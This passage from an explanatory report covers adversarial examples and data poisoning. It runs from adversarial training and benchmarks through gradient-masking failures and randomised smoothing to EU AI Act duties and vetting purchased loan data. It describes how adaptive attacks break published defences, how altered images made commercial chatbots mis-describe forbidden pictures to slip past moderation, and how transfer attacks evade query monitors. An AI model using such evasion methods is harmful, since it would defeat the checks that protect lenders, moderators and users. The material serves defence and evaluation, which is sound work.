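For the loan model, the inner problem has an exact answer, the one the helper used. When ε is 0.05, the worst noise shifts *z* by 0.6 towards the wrong decision. Adversarial training therefore treats every borrower who defaulted as if *z* were 0.6 lower, and every borrower who repaid as if it were 0.6 higher. Each weight adds to this shift, so training keeps a feature's weight only if the feature predicts defaults well enough to make up for it. The weight on the hour of the application, which predicts default only slightly, would probably fall to zero. The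 model becomes harder to fool but slightly less accurate on honest applicants.

A neural network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst noise with a method called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Move every pixel a small step by the fast gradient sign method.
3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.
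4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.

The developer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and crafts new noise for the next batch.

This search might miss the worst noise. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended at different noise patterns, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any other attack that relies on gradients, though tests on a handful of pictures don't prove it.

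Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89 percent accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. For the small photos of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46 percent. The networks also had to be much larger than networks that only classify ordinary pictures.

### The best results and what they cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly under attack. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with noise of at most 8/255 per pixel.

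| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best defended network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22 percent and a robust accuracy of 42.66 percent.

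These figures are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. The network in second place scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to its design cut that to 73.10 percent. Another network's score fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent in the same way.

Training a robust network takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step search makes each training step require nine times as much. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photos, but their best network learned from 300 million artificial ones, and training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict from the trend across many smaller networks that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

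They also showed altered photos to people, who agreed with the original labels only about 90 percent of the time. The noise had changed the other photos so much that their original labels no longer fitted. The test was small, but it suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is the wrong goal.

Defended models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs, even when no one attacks them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of 186 defended models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on a large collection of ordinary photos and 17.5 on the collection with 100 classes. CIFAR-10 models defended against a weaker kind of attack lost 3.5 points on average. These averages are less certain because about half of the comparisons used only a similar design. The averages also include models from as early as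 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models do better than average, with a mean accuracy of 93.65 percent on ordinary inputs.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training protects only against the kind of noise used in training and scales poorly to larger models. The 2026 attacks on commercial models used noise of 16/255, twice the leaderboard's limit for CIFAR-10.

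### Why so many published defences failed

Four published defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2 percent. Their designers had reported much better results, usually because they had tested the defence against attacks that it happened to disrupt.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, which is a form of gradient masking. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. They did this by working out what each defence did to the gradient and correcting for it, whereas Papernot and colleagues had bypassed masked gradients with a substitute model.

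Suppose the lender rounds every figure to one decimal place before scoring a form. Changing the applicant's debt from 0.60 to 0.61 then has no effect, so the measured gradient is zero. But rounding barely changes the form, so an attacker can leave it out when calculating the gradient and put it back when testing the result. Suppose he lowers debt and late bills by 0.06 each and raises time in the job by 0.06. The values are now 0.54, 0.14 and 0.46, which the lender rounds to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. That gives *z* = −1.0, and the lender approves the loan. Without rounding, the same changes would have lowered *z* only to −0.52.

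Several of the nine defences processed images in similar ways, for instance by compressing them. The strongest defence in one group had kept more than 60 percent accuracy in its designers' tests, but the adapted attack reduced this to zero.

Another defence resized each picture by a random amount, so the gradient changed every time. Its designers had called it "computationally impossible" to attack all the random choices together. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

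A failed defence can weaken a good one. One team replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values and combined this with adversarial training, claiming 80 percent accuracy. The adapted attack cut that to 30 percent, while Mądry and colleagues' method on its own kept 47 percent. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training. In the team's own tests, noise crafted on a different model had cut accuracy to 67 percent, doing more damage than noise crafted on the defended model itself, which was the same warning sign as in the 2017 test of distillation.

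Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defence below the level claimed for it. Most other defences of the period did worse. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts how adapted attacks defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and later thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. The problem has since returned with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking twelve well-known defences.

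### What a sound test must include

Most of these failures would have come to light earlier if the designers had attacked their own work properly. Athalye and colleagues' advice amounts to the following requirements:

- A precise claim, such as 90 percent accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel by an attacker who knows the whole model. The attacker should at least know the model's design and training method and be able to send queries.
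- An adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the test has to start again.
- Attacks with many steps, which run until the loss stops rising. A defence that only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust.
- A count by picture. If two attacks each fool the model on 40 percent of pictures, but on different ones, its robust accuracy is 20 percent, not 60.
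- Checks for masked gradients. With unlimited noise, accuracy should fall to zero. Larger noise should do more harm than smaller noise, many steps should work better than one, and random search should not find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Enough published detail, ideally with the code and the trained model, for others to repeat the attack.

Companies face the same issue with their products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, warns that testing a defence with fixed attacks misses what a resourceful attacker would do once he knew the defence.

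Even a model that passes all these tests may fall to an attack that nobody has thought of. Only a mathematical proof can rule that out, and it does so only for a stated set of changes.

### Voting over noisy copies

The best-known method with such a proof is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the leading answer wins with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, no change to the input shorter than

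*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies below. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand for a straight decision boundary. If an input lies a distance *R* from the boundary, a noisy copy crosses it only when the noise in that direction exceeds *R*, so a share Φ(*R*/σ) of the copies stays on the original side. Setting this share equal to *p* and solving for *R* gives the formula. The proof shows that a straight boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape and the same *p*, the attacker has to move the input at least as far.

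The loan model has a straight boundary, and the applicant with *z* = 0.2 is 0.2/√(4² + 5² + 3²), or 0.028, away from it. With σ = 0.5, the lender would refuse 52.3 percent of the noisy copies of her form, and the formula gives a radius of 0.028, equal to that distance. The helper who changed all three figures by 0.05 moved the form by 0.05 × √3 = 0.087, well beyond the guaranteed radius.

The radius limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) rather than the change to each pixel. A radius of 0.64 therefore allows little noise when the noise is spread over the whole image. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by about 0.012, or 3/255. In a photo of 299 × 299 pixels, which has 268,203 numbers, the attacker can change each by about a third of one brightness step. Noise of 16/255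 on every number in that larger photo would have a length of about 32.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* likewise states that certified radii are typically smaller than changes too faint for people to see. A larger σ would increase the radius if *p* stayed the same, but more noise also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers *p*.

Smoothing is also slow, because each answer requires many runs of the model, and those runs give only an estimate of *p*. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the lower bound on *p* at 99.9 percent confidence is still only 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23 when σ is 0.5.

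The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, or changes such as a rotation that looks minor but alters many pixels a lot. It ensures only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, so a smoothed model with a backdoor can give the attacker's answer with a large certified radius.

Other methods can prove that a classification will hold if no pixel changes by more than a set amount, but they greatly reduce accuracy. One such network from 2020, listed on RobustBench, provably withstands noise of up to 8/255 per pixel on 32.24 percent of CIFAR-10 photos, but correctly classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered ones.

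### Checks around the model

A company that rents its model can't retrain it, and may find smoothing too slow. It can still control what users see, how often they query the model and what happens after the model answers. Some of these measures don't stop noise crafted entirely on other models, because they work only against attacks that query the target.

| Measure | Does it stop query-based attacks? | Does it stop transfer attacks? |
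|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | No, but it slows them | No |
| Limiting queries | Only those that need many queries | No |
| Detecting suspicious query patterns | Sometimes | No |
| Checking inputs against a second source | Yes, if the source is independent | Yes, if the source is independent |
| Human review | Yes, for inputs that people examine | Yes, for inputs that people examine |

The verdicts on the last three measures follow from how the attacks work, since direct trials against recent attacks are harder to find.

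Hiding a model's probability scores increased the number of queries one attack on ordinary photos needed from 11,550 to 2.7 million. Commercial chatbots that describe pictures already return text without probabilities, but this did not stop the 2026 attacks by Nie and colleagues and by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy.

With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who needs 2.7 million queries per photo would take more than seven years for each one, unless he spread the work over many accounts. An attacker who needs 11,550 would finish in 12 days, and the smallest 2017 attacks, which used 800 queries, would take less than a day. A limit strict enough to stop these smallest attacks would also get in the way of many paying customers, and it would do nothing against a transfer attack.

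A monitor can look for similar pictures among these queries. An attacker who estimates a gradient sends dozens of nearly identical pictures, and one who searches along the decision boundary does much the same. In the version of their attack that sent queries, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy covered different parts of one picture and compared the model's descriptions. A service that compares each new input with recent ones could detect all of these attacks, though it might also flag an honest customer who edits a photo and tries again. The monitor has nothing to compare in a transfer attack, because the first picture the attacker sends is the finished one.

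Checking inputs against a second source doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change. If the lender takes debt and late bills from a credit agency, a doctored form fails whether the attacker used queries, a substitute model or guesswork. But the second source must not share the first one's weakness. Nie and colleagues show a single altered picture that made six commercial models describe the same false scene, so a company that asked a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer could get the same mistake twice. A delivery record, a payslip or a reading from another kind of sensor would be a better check.

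Human review can stop both kinds of attack because faint noise seldom changes what a person sees. Bartoldson and colleagues' altered photos are a partial exception, but they were tiny, and the noise was crafted against a network that is unusually hard to fool. The greater difficulty is choosing which cases people should review. If a system sends reviewers only its doubtful cases, as the phishing detector did, they will miss the strongest adversarial examples.

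Reviewers also need to see the original input rather than the model's description of it. When Nie and colleagues got forbidden pictures past two commercial models, the models' explanations described violent pictures as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen. A moderator who read only those explanations would have had no reason to open the pictures.

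## What do law and security guidance ask of those who run predictive systems?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, names both data poisoning and adversarial examples. It bans some practices and allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet certain requirements. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists among the high-risk systems any AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or establishes their credit score. This includes the lender's default model, but would not include a model that scored only companies.

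The Act classifies systems by purpose rather than by exposure to attack. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, a system whose main purpose is detecting fraud doesn't count as high-risk, even though fraudsters have a reason to attack it.

The Act also divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. EIMF's *EU AI Act* points out that a bank that builds its own model may be both.

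### The duty to resist attacks

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

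The article sets no figure for the poisoning rate or perturbation size a system must withstand, or for how much ordinary accuracy a provider may give up in exchange. The words "where appropriate" also leave room for judgement. A lender could argue that it doesn't need adversarial training if it gets its data on debt and late bills from a credit agency. That seems a fair reading, since the duty covers the whole system, not only the model.

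The broker who invented 500 borrowers is a difficult case, because the lender authorised him to submit records. But it didn't authorise him to invent them, so the duty probably covers him. A clerk who reverses a label by mistake is not attacking the system, so that case falls under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender that retrains on the loans it granted faces this risk, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

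Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, while Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers attacks under cybersecurity. Nolte et al. try to connect the two vocabularies in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They conclude that robustness and cybersecurity, as legal terms, both require resilience against disruptions of performance, and they find shortcomings in the provisions.

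Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An ordinary accuracy figure would satisfy the wording of this requirement, but a buyer could not tell from it whether the system has a backdoor.

### The duty to know the data

Article 10 never mentions poisoning, but it may matter more to a lender that merges databases. It covers the data for training, validation and testing, and it applies whether a record is false by accident or by design. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires governance practices that deal with, among other things:

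- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it
- how the developer labelled, cleaned, updated and combined it
- what the developer assumes the data measure
- which gaps or shortcomings prevent compliance, and how to address them

The third item applies when two firms that define default differently merge, because the lender's assumption about what the label measures is then wrong. Article 10 also requires the data to reflect the setting where the system will operate, so a lender has reason to ask whether farm loans belong in a model for city borrowers.

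The binding text requires data sets to be "free of errors" only "to the best extent possible", a qualifier that the short summary on the Commission's page leaves out. A single false record therefore doesn't put the lender in breach, though a failure to look for false records might.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline. The new dates are:

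- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which include credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices

A system already in service before the date that applies to it is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a change of design. Suppose the lender puts its model into service in November 2027 and retrains it on a purchased database a year later. The formula is the same and only the four parameters have changed, so the lender could claim that the design is unchanged, even though poisoned records do their damage during retraining.

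Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with existing financial law. Deployers of high-risk AI will have to monitor it, keep logs and report incidents, and banks already have related duties to manage risks, keep records and report major computer incidents. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* notes that the authority found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines.

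### The missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into requirements an engineer can test. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has been drafting these standards, including one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, by Davenport (2025), one of the committee's convenors, presents the requirements of Article 10 that bear on the data standards. The European Parliament and Council gave delays to the standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Their amendment requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time" rather than by a specific date.

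If a product meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components, the amended AI Act also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A lender that builds a model only for its own use probably can't rely on this provision.

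### Voluntary guidance

In the United States, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary, and following it is no defence in court, but it helps identify who could attack a system. It describes six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, its inputs and its source code, query access, and a limit on whether the attacker can choose labels. The lender can identify who has each one. The firm that sells the database controls both features and labels, while the broker controls only features. Applicants control some inputs, and anyone who can use an online eligibility check has query access. Whoever maintains the lender's software libraries controls source code.

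Vassilev and colleagues warn that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind they credit to cryptography, and that some theoretical results limit what common defences can achieve. Many defences are in use because they appear to work, so a new attack may defeat them. Voting and randomised smoothing offer guarantees, but only narrower ones. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, so neither the AI Act nor NIST gives the lender a numerical target.

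In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published the guidance *AI Data Security*. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift, the gradual change that makes old data unrepresentative of new cases. It recommends recording where data came from, checking files against cryptographic hashes, signing changes digitally and restricting access. For data from the web, it discusses the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, and tells developers to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before they use it.

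The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and the standards body ETSI developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. The code covers data poisoning on the assumption that developers will probably discover it only after training, if at all. It therefore recommends that they record where and when they obtained public training data, so that they can check their own files when someone reports an attack. This recommendation is modest, but it fits the experiments, in which filters often missed poisoned records.

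### A purchased database, step by step

Suppose the lender has 96,000 loans of its own and buys 4,000 more from a smaller firm. The table lists the measures in order and shows what supports each one. "Practice" means the step is based on general security or data management, not on experiments with poisoned models.

| Stage | What the lender does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Gets the origin and definitions of the data in writing | Practice |
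| Acceptance | Checks the file's hash and signature | Practice; detects changes, not lies |
| Inspection | Compares the two files before merging them | Practice |
| Inspection | Traces a random sample back to bank records | Sampling theory |
| Merging | Marks each record with its source and saves the old version | Practice |
| Training | Filters out odd records | Experiments; weak against attackers who know the filter |
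| Training | Trains with and without the purchased records | Experiments in part; accuracy tests miss backdoors |
| Release | Has someone attack the finished system | Experiments, if the attack fits the defence |
| Use | Checks applicants' figures with an independent source | Reasoning; few direct trials |
| Use | Limits queries and hides scores | Experiments; no help against transfer attacks |
| Use | Compares outcomes with forecasts | Practice |

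A lender's contract to buy loan records should state what each column means, how the seller defines a default, who could edit the records and why the seller collected them. The amended AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools, services, components or processes. That list doesn't mention datasets, so the lender shouldn't assume the law requires the seller to provide these details.

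The lender has to compare the purchased file with its own before merging them, because merging hides errors. Suppose 8 percent of borrowers in each file defaulted, but the seller reversed its labels. The purchased file would then show a default rate of 92 percent, which would be easy to notice. If that file makes up 4 percent of the merged records, the merged rate is 0.96 × 8 + 0.04 × 92, or about 11.4 percent, which could be mistaken for the result of a bad year.

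A comparison of averages won't find a few invented borrowers, but tracing individual records might. If a share *c* of the records is false and the lender traces *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

If the lender traces 300 records and 1 percent of the data is false, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.5 percent is false, or 20 of the 4,000 records, the chance falls to 78 percent, and the lender must trace about 600 records to bring it back to 95 percent. The formula assumes that tracing a false record reveals that it is false, so the evidence must come from a source the seller doesn't control, such as the borrower's bank.

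When the lender merges the purchased records with its own, it adds a column for the source of each record and stores a hashed copy of the file used to train each version of the model. It then trains one model on its own loans and another on the merged file, and tests both on verified loans of its own that it kept out of training. If the second model does worse, the lender has a reason to reject the purchase. If it does equally well, the lender has ruled out general damage, but the model may still have learned a planted rule that approves every request for an amount ending in 37.

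In an adaptive attack on this system, the attacker alters the figures on the form and also tries to get a false payslip past the staff.

The model trained only on the lender's own loans is worth keeping. The lender can run it in the background and flag applicants whom the new model approves but the old one would have refused. The purchased records changed the outcome for these applicants, who would include most people who used a backdoor to get a loan. Staff can review their applications before any money goes out. The comparison doesn't help if the lender's own records contain the same poison.

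Suppose the lender grants 200 such loans and the new model predicts that 8 percent will default. That would be 16 defaults, and chance would typically move the number by √(200 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 4. If 30 borrowers default, chance is unlikely to be the cause. A recession could also cause this, so the lender should check whether its other loans are doing equally badly. The warning comes late, because a default that counts only after 90 days can't appear in the first three months.

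If the excess is confined to these loans, the lender returns to the old model, stops retraining and looks for the records that caused it. It can use the source column to remove all 4,000 purchased loans at once, and the logs to identify which applicants to review again.
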